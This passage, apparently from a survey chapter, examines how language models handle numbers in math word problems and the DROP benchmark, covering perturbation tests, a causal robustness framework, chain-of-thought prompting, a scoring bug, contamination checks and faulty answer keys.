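In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with NAQANet, the first reading-comprehension model built for DROP. They changed only the network's internal representation of each number. If the passage mentions a 53-yard field goal, the network might receive the representation of 1,590. When the network selects that number, the program still outputs 53, so the original answer remains valid.

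NAQANet scored 67.7 F1 on questions about the largest or smallest item in a passage, well above its overall score of 49.2. Adding a number up to 20 to every value lowered its score on these questions to 64.1, and multiplying every value by a number between 11 and 100 lowered it to 32.0. The overall score fell by only about 10 points, partly because NAQANet can answer many subtraction questions from the surrounding words. To find the years between two events, for example, it only has to assign a plus sign to the later year and a minus sign to the earlier one.

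Writing numbers as words produced a similar pattern. The score on largest-or-smallest questions fell by 3.9 points when the program converted numbers up to 20, and by 21.6 points when it converted numbers from 21 to 100. DROP's passages rarely spell out larger numbers, so NAQANet's training data contained few in that form.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, tested newer models by changing the numbers in the passage, question and answer. They altered quantities, sums of money and plain counts, but left dates, times and percentages unchanged because altering them could produce impossible values, such as the 2,500th of May. The table shows exact-match scores on the development set.

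| Reader | Original | Add 10 | Add 100 | Multiply by 10 | Multiply by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 46.2% | 40.9% | 38.3% | 30.2% | 23.0% |
| NumNet | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 39.8% | 27.6% |
| GenBERT | 68.8% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 45.4% | 42.8% |
| NumNet+ | 81.1% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 55.0% |

The scores for multiplication are sound in principle. For example, if a town has 49,927 people, 18,009 households and 12,192 families, the total is 80,128, and multiplying all three numbers by 100 also multiplies the total by 100.

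The same rule does not cover addition, although Kim and colleagues argue that it does. The difference between 60 and 40 is 20, and it is still 20 after 100 is added to both numbers, but the altered answer key has 120. The key is also wrong for sums, because 160 + 140 is 200 more than 60 + 40 and the key adds only 100. The scoring also accepts the original answer if it is between 0 and 9, so some small differences are still marked correctly, but this one is not.

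The readers' scores fit this explanation. NumNet+ lost almost 18 points when 10 was added, but only one more point when 100 was added. If the size of the numbers were the main problem, adding 100 should have lowered the score much more. A faulty answer key would mark correct subtractions wrong about equally often in both tests. The two addition columns are therefore poor evidence about how readers handle unfamiliar numbers.

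The losses from multiplying the numbers are harder to dismiss. NumNet lost more than half of its correct answers when the factor was 100, and NumNet+ lost about a third. Both models leave addition and subtraction to a program, so larger numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. The changed numbers must have affected how the models chose what to calculate or copy. They may have learned, for example, that the length of a field goal usually has two digits. NumNet also uses a graph of which numbers are larger than others, and this graph changes when the attack multiplies some numbers but leaves dates and percentages alone.

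Because GenBERT writes its answers digit by digit, Kim and colleagues could test whether another way of writing numbers would help. Their format, E-digit, gives each digit with its power of ten, so 2015 becomes "2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0", where "2 e 3" means 2 × 10³. They retrained GenBERT on the original DROP questions in this format, without adding larger numbers.

| Number format | Exact match, original numbers | Exact match, multiplied by 100 |
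|---|---|---|
| GenBERT's usual format | 68.8% | 42.8% |
| E-digit | 68.1% | 57.9% |

The new format reduced the loss from 26 points to about 10, so much of GenBERT's difficulty with large numbers came from their format in its input and output. Separating the digits without marking their places raised the score on multiplied numbers only to 45.0%.

Wallace and colleagues had reduced the same weakness in NAQANet through training. For each training question about comparisons or about the largest or smallest item, they included a copy with the passage's numbers multiplied by up to 10 and then increased by up to 20. They then tested the model on larger changes, multiplying the numbers by 11 to 20 and adding 21 to 40. The additional training doubled NAQANet's F1 score on questions about the largest or smallest item in these test passages.

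## Separating the effect of wording from the effect of numbers

Some of SVAMP's variations change the correct answer and others don't, so its usual score doesn't distinguish between reacting to irrelevant changes and missing relevant ones. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measures each fault separately, both for changes in the numbers and for changes in the text. It defines a solver as robust if its answer stays the same when the correct answer does, and sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does.

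### Paths from the problem to the answer

Suppose Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and a solver must find how many he has now. Stolfo and colleagues divide such a problem into the numbers (12 and 13), the operation (addition) and the surface form, which is all the wording that doesn't affect the operation. Replacing Mark with Mary or the trees with roses changes only the surface form.

They arrange these parts in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. The numbers and the operation determine the correct result. In a solver that works as intended, the numbers and the operation affect the prediction only through that result, and the surface form doesn't affect the prediction. A direct arrow from the numbers or the surface form to the prediction represents a shortcut. For example, a model may answer 100 +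 100 correctly partly because the number 100 is common in its training text.

The intended route is to find the operation and then apply it to the numbers. This is Stolfo and colleagues' guess at how people solve these problems.

In research on causation, the influences to be separated here are called total and direct effects. The total effect of one thing on another includes every path between them, while the direct effect excludes paths that run through something in between. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make clots more likely. The pill's total effect on clots combines both influences, so it depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise become pregnant. To find the direct effect, a researcher has to hold pregnancy constant.

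Changing the numbers in a word problem can also change the correct result, which may itself affect a model's answer. An experimenter can't set the result separately, because the numbers determine it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore chose new numbers that give the same result as the old ones.

### Scoring four imaginary solvers

If Mark's numbers change from 12 and 13 to 10 and 15, the correct answer is still 25, so any change in the prediction is a direct effect of the numbers. If they change to 12 and 20, the correct answer becomes 32 and the prediction should change too. In the table, an effect is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise.

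| Solver | 12 + 13 | 10 + 15 | 12 + 20 | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 25 | 25 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the second number | 13 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds correctly, then adds 1 | 26 | 26 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

An ideal solver has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. The solver that always answers 25 has 0 for both effects, because it is perfectly robust but completely insensitive. The solver that copies a number is sensitive but not robust, so both effects are close to 1. The same is true of random guessing, since two random guesses between 1 and 300 differ 299 times out of 300. A high total effect is therefore a good sign only if the direct effect is low, and the most useful figure is the total effect minus the direct effect. This difference is 1 for the ideal solver and about 0 for the other three.

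The change to 12 + 20 is a simplification, because Stolfo and colleagues changed both numbers every time. If they had changed only the second, a solver that copied the first number would have answered 12 before and after, and would have seemed insensitive to the change.

They call this measure change of prediction. If r is the solver's most probable answer before the change and r′ is its most probable answer afterwards, then

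change of prediction = 1 if r ≠ r′, and 0 if r = r′

The average over many pairs of problems is the share of pairs in which the prediction changed. This measure does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. The solver in the last row of the table gets perfect scores although it is always wrong, so the effects are only meaningful alongside accuracy.

Stolfo and colleagues also used a measure that does involve the correct answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including every number. Let g be the correct result before the change and g′ the correct result afterwards, and let P and P′ be the model's probabilities before and after. Then

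relative change in confidence = ½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to 25 and 0.02 to 32 for 12 + 13, and 0.03 to 25 and 0.5 to 32 for 12 + 20. The first fraction is (0.6 − 0.03) / 0.03 = 19, the second is (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 24, and their average is 21.5. The average should be large here because the correct answer changed, and it should be close to 0 when the correct answer stays the same.

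### Text templates and swapped stories

Stolfo and colleagues took problems from ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP and replaced the numbers with blanks, which gave them 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three. They kept only problems whose question begins with "How many", because a program could turn such a question into an unfinished statement, like "the number of trees that he will have is", where the next word should be the answer. They checked some of these conversions by hand.

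The program filled the blanks with whole numbers from 1 to 300 and kept the results in the same range. This limit was meant to ensure that a model would process each number as a single unit of text. Stolfo and colleagues took the most probable of these 300 numbers as the model's prediction, even if the model gave another word a higher probability.

To test the effect of wording, they kept the numbers and changed the text template. The table shows shortened versions of their examples, with the correct answers in brackets.

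| Change | One problem | The other problem | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same answer | A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each (130) | It has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each (130) | Direct effect of the numbers |
| New numbers, new answer | Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends (3) | Ruby shares 35 candies among 5 friends (7) | Total effect of the numbers |
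| New text, same operation | A shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts (102) | A ride costs 6 tickets, and 17 friends want to go (102) | Direct effect of the surface form |
| New text, new operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles. How many does Charles have? (17) | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 (29) | Total effect of the text |

The main experiment covered thirteen language models of the GPT family:

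- five sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2
- four models from the research group EleutherAI, of which the largest are GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion
- four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, three of them with 175 billion parameters

Unlike the other nine models, the GPT-3 versions had been instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow users' requests. Stolfo and colleagues later added three sizes of the LLaMA model and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest. They tested most models on 500 pairs per text template for each type of change, but used only 20 for GPT-3, GPT-NeoX and the LLaMA models to save money and computing time.

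### Approximations for GPT-3

OpenAI's interface did not supply all the probabilities that the confidence measure requires. It normally listed only the five most likely next words. OpenAI raised this limit to 100 for the main tests, but the correct answer was still missing from the list in some cases (fewer than 10%).

For total effects, Stolfo and colleagues could often replace a missing probability with that of the last word in the model's top 100. Suppose the model assigns 0.8 to 25 when the problem is 12 + 13, but 25 is not among the top 100 words when the problem is 12 + 20. If the last of those words has a probability of 0.0001, the probability of 25 can be no higher, so the estimated change is no larger than the true one. When the starting probability was missing, they counted that part of the change as 0.

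The direct-effect estimates exclude every pair with a missing probability, which is a less cautious choice. If the correct answer stays the same but drops out of the model's top 100, the model has failed badly, yet the pair is excluded. The confidence measure may therefore make GPT-3 look more robust than it was.

The change-of-prediction figures avoid this problem because they require only the most likely number. They are also the only figures for the LLaMA models, which split numbers into digits, making the probability of 25 hard to compare with that of 130.

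### Model size and instruction tuning

The smallest GPT-2 models behaved somewhat like the solver that always answers 25. Their predictions changed less often than those of other models, whether or not the correct answer had changed. The very smallest tended to predict round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30. Medium-sized models changed their predictions more often, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed.

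The table shows the gap between the total and direct effects, measured by change of prediction, for problems with two numbers. An ideal solver would have a gap of 100 points.

| Model | Parameters | Instruction tuning | Gap for numbers | Gap for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | No | 5.2 points | |
| LLaMA, smallest version | 7 billion | No | 9.0 points | |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | Yes | 9.5 points | |
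| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 175 billion | Yes | 84 points | 76 points |

GPT-NeoX looks far better than this by the confidence measure. The total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times the direct effect, compared with about 30 times for GPT-J. But small probabilities easily produce large ratios. If the probability of 32 rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 when 32 becomes the correct answer, it increases 200-fold, yet the model is still unlikely to predict 32.

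The ratios also depend on the formula. In a short 2022 workshop version of the paper, Stolfo and colleagues reported a ratio of only 12 for GPT-J. When the correct answer stayed the same, they took the larger of the two fractions instead of their average. If the probability of 25 falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the two fractions are 0.2 and about −0.17. The larger is 0.2, but the average is only 0.017 because the fractions nearly cancel. The averaging formula in the full 2023 version therefore makes small direct effects look much smaller, which may explain part of the rise from 12 to 30.

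GPT-J was almost always wrong. The workshop paper plots the accuracy of every model except Davinci on a scale that ends at 2%. Robustness means little at that level, because the model has hardly any correct answers to preserve.

GPT-3 Davinci-003 was the first clear success. When the numbers changed but the correct answer did not, it changed its prediction in 17% of pairs. The gap between this rate and the rate when the correct answer did change was 84 points, so it must have changed its prediction nearly every time the correct answer changed. Random guessing would do that too, so the model's success lies in its low direct effect, the 17%. The Davinci model in the workshop paper had already reached gaps of 63 points for numbers and 57 for text.

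Davinci, however, had the highest direct effect of all the GPT models by the confidence measure. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model giving the same answer while the probability of that answer varied a lot. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5, for instance, would leave the prediction unchanged.

It is unclear whether the Davinci models succeeded because of their size or their training. They were much larger than the other models and had also been instruction-tuned, and the experiment included no untuned model of the same size. The LLaMA results suggest that size helps, since the gap widened from the smallest version to the largest. But GPT-NeoX has nearly three times as many parameters as the smallest LLaMA and a smaller gap, so other differences between models also matter.

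Comparing Alpaca with the smallest LLaMA isolates the effect of instruction tuning, which made almost no difference to the gap. Alpaca changed its predictions less often than LLaMA both when it should and when it shouldn't, so it was more robust but less sensitive. Other instruction tuning may still help with arithmetic, since Alpaca's training covered everyday requests such as writing emails, and versions of Davinci with different training had clearly different results. Davinci-003, for example, had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. OpenAI had not published enough detail for Stolfo and colleagues to identify what made the difference.

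### Problems with three numbers

On problems with three numbers, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 17% to 87%, meaning that it nearly always changed its prediction even though the correct answer stayed the same. Stolfo and colleagues call this a loss of robustness, which fits their definition, but the cause may be ordinary.

Suppose a solver answers each problem correctly with probability a, its errors are random, and it never makes the same wrong prediction twice. Its prediction then stays the same only when it gets both problems right, so

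direct effect = 1 − a²

A direct effect of 17% corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and one of 87% to about 36%. These accuracies were not measured, but they show that the direct effect can rise this much simply because the problems are harder, even if the model is not biased toward particular numbers.

The test also can't distinguish misreading from miscalculation. A solver that wrongly multiplies the numbers of Mark's trees answers 156 for 12 and 13 and 150 for 10 and 15. A solver that correctly chooses addition but gets one of the sums wrong also changes its prediction. The direct effect is 1 in both cases.

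Miscalculation is a likely cause because the models had to give the answer immediately, without any written working. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, studied how much this matters in newer models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They used SVAMP and GSM8K, a collection of school problems that need two to eight steps. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Cheng and colleagues split the task into separate tests:

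- solve the complete problem (10)
- write the expression without calculating it (12 × 50/60)
- write the expression when letters replace the numbers (x × y/60)
- calculate the expression without seeing the story (10)

When the models could not write out their working, they were better at forming the expression than at calculating its value. The table shows the average rise in accuracy across four models when they could.

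| Test | Gain from written working |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 62.8 points |
| Calculation only | 58.7 points |
| Expression with numbers | 17.6 points |
| Expression with letters | 6.7 points |

Written working thus helped mainly with the calculation. If Davinci-003 was similar, much of its loss on problems with three numbers came from doing several calculations at once. Misreading probably contributed too, since the newer models often made mistakes in forming expressions. When letters replaced the numbers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model was right only 45.7% of the time.

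Cheng and colleagues also found evidence that this Llama model follows the route in the causal graph, at least on simple problems. Information about the operation appeared at the end of the prompt around layers 13 and 14 (layers are the successive stages in which a language model processes text), and the calculation followed from about layer 18. They took the model's internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y and inserted it while the model was processing a problem that required 5 + 3. When they did this in the layers that identify the operation, the prediction changed from 8 to 2, which is 5 − 3. The model had therefore represented subtraction in a form that it could apply to other numbers and another story.

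### What a swapped story changes

The effect of the text is harder to interpret than the effect of the numbers. Rewriting a problem about T-shirts in a shop as one about tickets for a ride can change the names, objects, sentence structure and length all at once. If the model's prediction changes, something in the text affected it, but we can't tell which difference was responsible. The new problem may also be harder.

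For the same reason, Stolfo and colleagues' comparison of text and numbers is uncertain. The surface form of the text had a smaller direct effect than the numbers in the models without instruction tuning, but a larger one in Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. They suggest that large instruction-tuned models are more easily misled by a problem's wording. But the text test replaces the whole story, whereas the number test leaves every word in place, so a larger effect may not mean wording is the greater weakness.

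A cleaner test would change only the words that determine the operation. Stolfo and colleagues noted that this would require careful manual editing, as in the expert contrast sets for DROP. They instead compared the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the surface form to roughly estimate how strongly the operation influenced the prediction. This let them test thousands of pairs but gave them less control over each one.

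They also repeated the test by Patel and colleagues in which solvers answer problems without the question. The gap between total and direct effects disappeared, as it would with random guessing, and they concluded that patterns in the stories had not distorted their measurements. This check is weaker than it seems because they had turned the question into the unfinished statement that ends in "is", and removing it may also have removed the only sign that a number should come next. Patel and colleagues did not have this problem, since their solvers always wrote an equation, whatever the text.

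The models' training data may include the original problems. Changing the numbers makes a memorized answer useless, but a model could still have memorized which operation the story requires.

Stolfo and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, republished the results without adding newer ones and concluded that robustness could still improve a lot. That was true of Davinci-003 when it had to answer in a single step, but the results don't show how robust a model is when it writes out its working. Change of prediction could still measure this, because it compares only final answers and doesn't need a model's probabilities.

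## Large language models' scores on the original tests, and errors in the answer keys

Language models now score close to the practical limit on the original tests, because the models have improved and because they write out their working. Most of the answers still marked wrong on SVAMP and DROP are due to errors in the answer keys.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers usually tested early large language models on arithmetic by giving them a few sample questions with answers, followed by the question to solve. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the samples, adding reasoning steps to the answers. In one sample, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary sample answer gives just the total, 11. The new one first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A language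 model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so it writes similar steps for the new problem before answering.

This method, chain-of-thought prompting, needs no further training. Wei and colleagues wrote eight samples and used them for SVAMP, ASDiv and GSM8K. The last row of the table gives the best earlier score by a system trained for the task.

| Model | SVAMP, answer only | SVAMP, with working | ASDiv, answer only | ASDiv, with working |
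|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 29.5% | 37.5% | 40.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 65.7% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| Codex | 69.9% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 69.4% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Best earlier trained system | 57.4% | | 75.3% | |

Writing out the steps raised PaLM's score far more on GSM8K, from 17.9% to 56.9%, than on SVAMP. SVAMP problems need fewer steps, so there is less working to write out. Small models gained little or got worse. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 6.1% to 3.1% on SVAMP.

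To find out why the method helps, Wei and colleagues tried other kinds of sample on LaMDA. When the samples gave only an equation before the answer, LaMDA solved 35.1% of SVAMP, so writing down the equation accounted for most of the gain. When it had to write a row of dots instead, it solved 28.0%, about the same as with no working, so producing more text before the answer did not help by itself.

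Having a program redo the calculations in the models' working raised LaMDA's score by another 4.6 points on SVAMP and 6.8 on ASDiv. PaLM gained only 0.8 points on SVAMP and lost 1.3 on ASDiv, so miscalculations accounted for few of its remaining errors.

### Models that did not train on one small collection

In 2021, Graph2Tree scored 82.2% on ASDiv-A and 43.8% on SVAMP. PaLM scored 72.1% on ASDiv and 69.4% on SVAMP without written working, and with written working it scored higher on SVAMP than on ASDiv. The large gap between the two tests has disappeared, although the comparison is rough because ASDiv also contains types of problem that SVAMP leaves out.

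The likely reason is that the two systems learned from different material. Graph2Tree was trained on about 3,600 problems from MAWPS and ASDiv-A, where the right equation usually uses every number in the text. PaLM was trained on a large amount of general text and given only eight sample problems before each test, so it is unlikely to have learned the same shortcut from ASDiv-A. It may still have learned from ordinary English to associate giving something away with subtraction.

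However, a prompted model's score depends on the examples in its prompt. LaMDA's score ranged from 32.8% to 38.7% on SVAMP and from 44.1% to 48.7% on ASDiv with different sets of examples, all of which included written working. When different teams test two models, a difference of a few points between the scores may come from the prompts.

### Which tests developers still report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives DROP F1 scores of 80.9 for GPT-4 and 64.1 for GPT-3.5. NumNet+, which was trained on DROP, had already scored 84.8. Later models did not seem to improve much. Gill and colleagues measured 83.1 for GPT-4o in 2025, well below the human score of 96.4.

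Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe how such tests fall out of use in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* Models first score below 50%, then improve until their scores level off at around 90% to 95%. Researchers then blame the remaining errors on the test and move to a harder one. SVAMP followed this pattern, with scores rising from 43.8% to 93.7%. Vendrow and colleagues took the higher figure from a 2023 paper, which suggests that by early 2025 few people were still trying to beat it.

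There is no clear date when developers stopped reporting SVAMP and ASDiv scores. By late 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had left even the harder GSM8K out of some of their releases. Academic researchers kept using the older tests. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of language models and word problems up to the end of 2024 and found that 64 used SVAMP, 24 used ASDiv and 146 used GSM8K.

Researchers still use DROP to test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, lists DROP scores from about 30 to 72 for Metis and other open base models. One model scored 77.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 53.7 on DROP, while another scored 68.2 on MMLU and 71.7 on DROP. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a different version of DROP, which uses 6,114 of the development questions, gives the model no examples,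 and counts only exact matches as correct. DROP scores from different reports are therefore hard to compare.

### How right answers scored zero

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, added DROP to its public ranking of open models. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the ranking's other tests. In the comments on Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" to the first question but then started writing a new passage about a basketball team.

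The fault arose from the way two programs handled such answers. Hugging Face gives an example in which the correct answer is again 10:

1. The model writes "10". Because it is imitating the samples in its prompt, it adds two line breaks and continues with "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360."
2. The testing program stops the model at the first full stop, so this whole sentence becomes part of the answer.
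3. The scoring program splits the answer at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks. "10" and "Passage" therefore stay together as one piece.
4. The program converts every piece that is a number into a standard form. The 10 in the answer key becomes "10.0", but the joined piece is not a number and stays as it is.
5. A later step separates "10" from "Passage". The program now compares "10" with "10.0", finds no match, and gives a score of 0.

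Fixing only the number format would not have helped much, because F1 also penalizes extra words. In this example, the program counts seven different words and numbers. If the 10 had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, giving an F1 score of 0.25.

The program stopped a model's output at a full stop, which also cut off decimals. A model that tried to answer 12.25 got only as far as "12". In a closer check of five models, none got a decimal answer right. Hugging Face estimates that in 10% of cases the model had started to write the correct decimal when the program stopped it.

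The fault lowered the scores of some good models more than those of weak ones, because a model that imitated the samples well was more likely to add another passage after its answer. When Hugging Face cut the existing answers at the first line break and rescored them, DROP scores agreed much better with scores on other tests. But this could not restore the lost decimals, and correct results would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

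The scoring program followed DROP's official code closely. That code worked for readers such as NAQANet, which could not run on into another passage.

### Test items in the training data

Unlike the solvers of 2021, a language model may have been trained on SVAMP before being tested on it, because its training text includes much of the public internet. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes cases where the training data contain only the input of a test item from cases where they also contain the answer. The distinction is important for DROP because its passages come from Wikipedia, so a model's training data may include a passage many times but not the question about it.

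*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports an early check in which OpenAI looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then scored the model on the rest. OpenAI marked DROP, among other tests, for closer examination. A match can come from the passage alone, so it does not show that GPT-3 had seen DROP's questions or answers.

The report on GPT-4 gives more direct figures. OpenAI checked 1,000 DROP examples and estimated that about 21% overlapped with the training data. GPT-4 scored 82.5 on the whole sample and 82.8 on the examples without overlap. If x is its score on the overlapping examples, then

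0.79 × 82.8 + 0.21 × x = 82.5

which gives x ≈ 81. GPT-4 thus did no better on the examples it might have seen. This is good evidence against a large effect, though such a check can miss reworded copies, and the overlapping questions may have been harder to begin with.

Nobody seems to have published a similar check for SVAMP or ASDiv. Contamination could do more harm there, because both datasets are online with an equation and answer for every problem, and the problems are short enough to memorize whole.

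### Faulty items in SVAMP and DROP

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know how many of the models' remaining errors on old tests were real mistakes rather than faults in the tests. They took random samples from fifteen tests, including 300 problems from SVAMP and 250 questions from DROP, and gave them to several leading language models. They inspected an item by hand whenever at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed items that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written.

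| | SVAMP | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Items sampled | 300 | 250 |
| Removed | 27 | 41 |
| Answer corrected | 3 | 6 |
| Share removed or corrected | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Share of models' errors due to faulty items | 77% | 77% |

These shares are minimums, because a faulty item goes unnoticed if every model gives the expected answer. The team's dataset page on Hugging Face now lists 32 removed SVAMP problems instead of 27. It also lists 177 revised DROP answers, but nearly all of these only add acceptable wordings, such as "21 points" beside "21". ASDiv was not among the fifteen tests.

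In one SVAMP problem that Vendrow and colleagues corrected, Allan comes to the park with 5 balloons and Jake with 6, and Jake buys 3 more there. The question is how many balloons Jake brought. The right answer is 6, but the answer key has 9, which is how many Jake had in the end. In another problem, 28 cookies are divided equally among 14 bags, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The key has 2, the number of cookies in each bag, instead of 14.

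In both cases, the key fits a different question about the same story. Many SVAMP problems are existing problems with a changed question, so the equations for these two may be left over from the originals. SVAMP was meant to expose solvers that ignore the question and combine the numbers in the usual way, but on these problems such solvers are marked right and those that read the question are marked wrong.

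Other SVAMP problems have no sensible answer. In one, a grasshopper jumps 2 inches farther than "the grasshopper", and the solver must find how far a frog jumped. In another, Frank takes 664 days to read a book with 2 chapters, and the key gives his reading rate as 332 chapters per day. Some of DROP's wrong keys are counting errors. One question asks how many days passed between the end of a battle on 29 September and an execution on 10 October, and the key gives 12 instead of 11.

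### The highest score a perfect solver could expect

These faults limit what a raw score can measure. In the SVAMP sample, 270 of the 300 problems were sound and had the right answer in the key. A perfect solver would therefore score at least 90%, but the rest of its score would depend on whether its answers to the other 30 happened to match the key.

The 24 models in the final comparison made an average of 18.8 errors on the original sample and 4.3 on the cleaned one, so the faulty problems accounted for about 14.5 errors per model. A perfect solver that made the same number of errors on those problems would score about 95%. A model that scores 96% on the original SVAMP is not necessarily better than one that scores 94%, since the difference could come entirely from their responses to problems without a proper answer.

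The limit is lower for DROP. The models averaged 6.6 errors on the 209 cleaned questions. Since faulty items caused 77% of the errors on the original sample, the models must have averaged about 29 errors before the cleaning, about 22 of them caused by faulty items. A perfect reader that lost the same 22 marks would score about 91%. This figure is accuracy as Vendrow and colleagues measured it, allowing for some differences in wording, so it is not directly comparable with F1.

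The cleaned version of DROP helps to explain why scores on the original seemed to stop improving. GPT-4o's F1 score of 83.1 on the original suggests that it still makes many mistakes, but on the cleaned questions two versions of the model made only 3 and 4 errors, an accuracy of about 98%. The cleaned test was easier in some ways, because the models wrote out their working and the key accepted more wordings. Removing ambiguous questions may also have removed some difficult but fair ones. Even so, most of the gap between GPT-4o's original score and a perfect one probably had little to do with its ability to read.

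The faulty keys also provide some evidence about contamination. A model that had memorized SVAMP's answers would repeat the key's answer that Jake brought 9 balloons. On average, the models disagreed with the key on about half of the faulty items, so they had not memorized the whole key. But this evidence is weak, because Vendrow and colleagues could find a faulty item only if at least one model disagreed with the key.

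### Errors that remained after cleaning

The table gives the number of errors that some of the models made on the cleaned tests.

| Model | SVAMP, 273 problems | DROP, 209 questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6 | 3 |
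| Mistral Small | 11 | 25 |

OpenAI's o1 made no errors on either test, though with samples of this size its true error rate could still be about 1%. Most models made at least one error on each test, and Vendrow and colleagues examined the models' working to find out why.

One DROP question asks which of two events happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Several models correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but then gave the blockade as their answer. To check whether this error was systematic, Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 new passages about historical events and asked the same kind of question about each, with the two events in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small were wrong more than 85% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. DROP contains too few questions of this kind for these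 errors to affect its overall score much.

Vendrow and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up answers that were already whole numbers in two problems from SVAMP and GSM8K. For a school with 67 classrooms of 66 pupils and buses with 6 seats each, the model correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Rounding up is right in many school problems about buses, so the model may have learned to associate doing so with the story rather than with a remainder.

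Strohmaier and colleagues tested newer models in 2025, including GPT-5, and marked the answers by hand. In a random sample of 100 SVAMP problems, they found 9 that made no sense and another 17 that were solvable but unrealistic. Vendrow and colleagues had a similar result, removing 27 of 300 problems, which is also 9%.

| Model | Acceptable answers, SVAMP sample |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.6% |
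| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6% |
| o3 | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% |

The newest models do no better than GPT-4o-mini here, but this does not mean that they still struggle with arithmetic. o3 solved each of the 74 ordinary problems in the sample in all five attempts, so every mark it lost was on the other 26. Strohmaier and colleagues accepted an answer to a nonsensical problem only if the model refused to solve it or repaired the problem in a reasonable way. Under a standard answer key, the expected number earns a mark and a justified refusal earns none, so the same answer can count as a success in one evaluation of SVAMP and a failure in another.

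In late 2026, models still made occasional mistakes on elementary tasks, though the best evidence comes from a new test rather than these three. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. They passed an average of 85.8% of groups when passing required answering all four questions correctly on all four attempts. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of groups, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain groups. Most involved reading pictures, and only 3 of the 136 groups test basic arithmetic.

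While building their test, Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. This makes a test harder, but it also selects for faulty questions, because models are especially likely to disagree with a wrong answer key. After a further review, they discarded 115 of the 251 groups that had passed a check with human volunteers. The reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unreliable automatic marking.

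## Perturbed problems given to large language models

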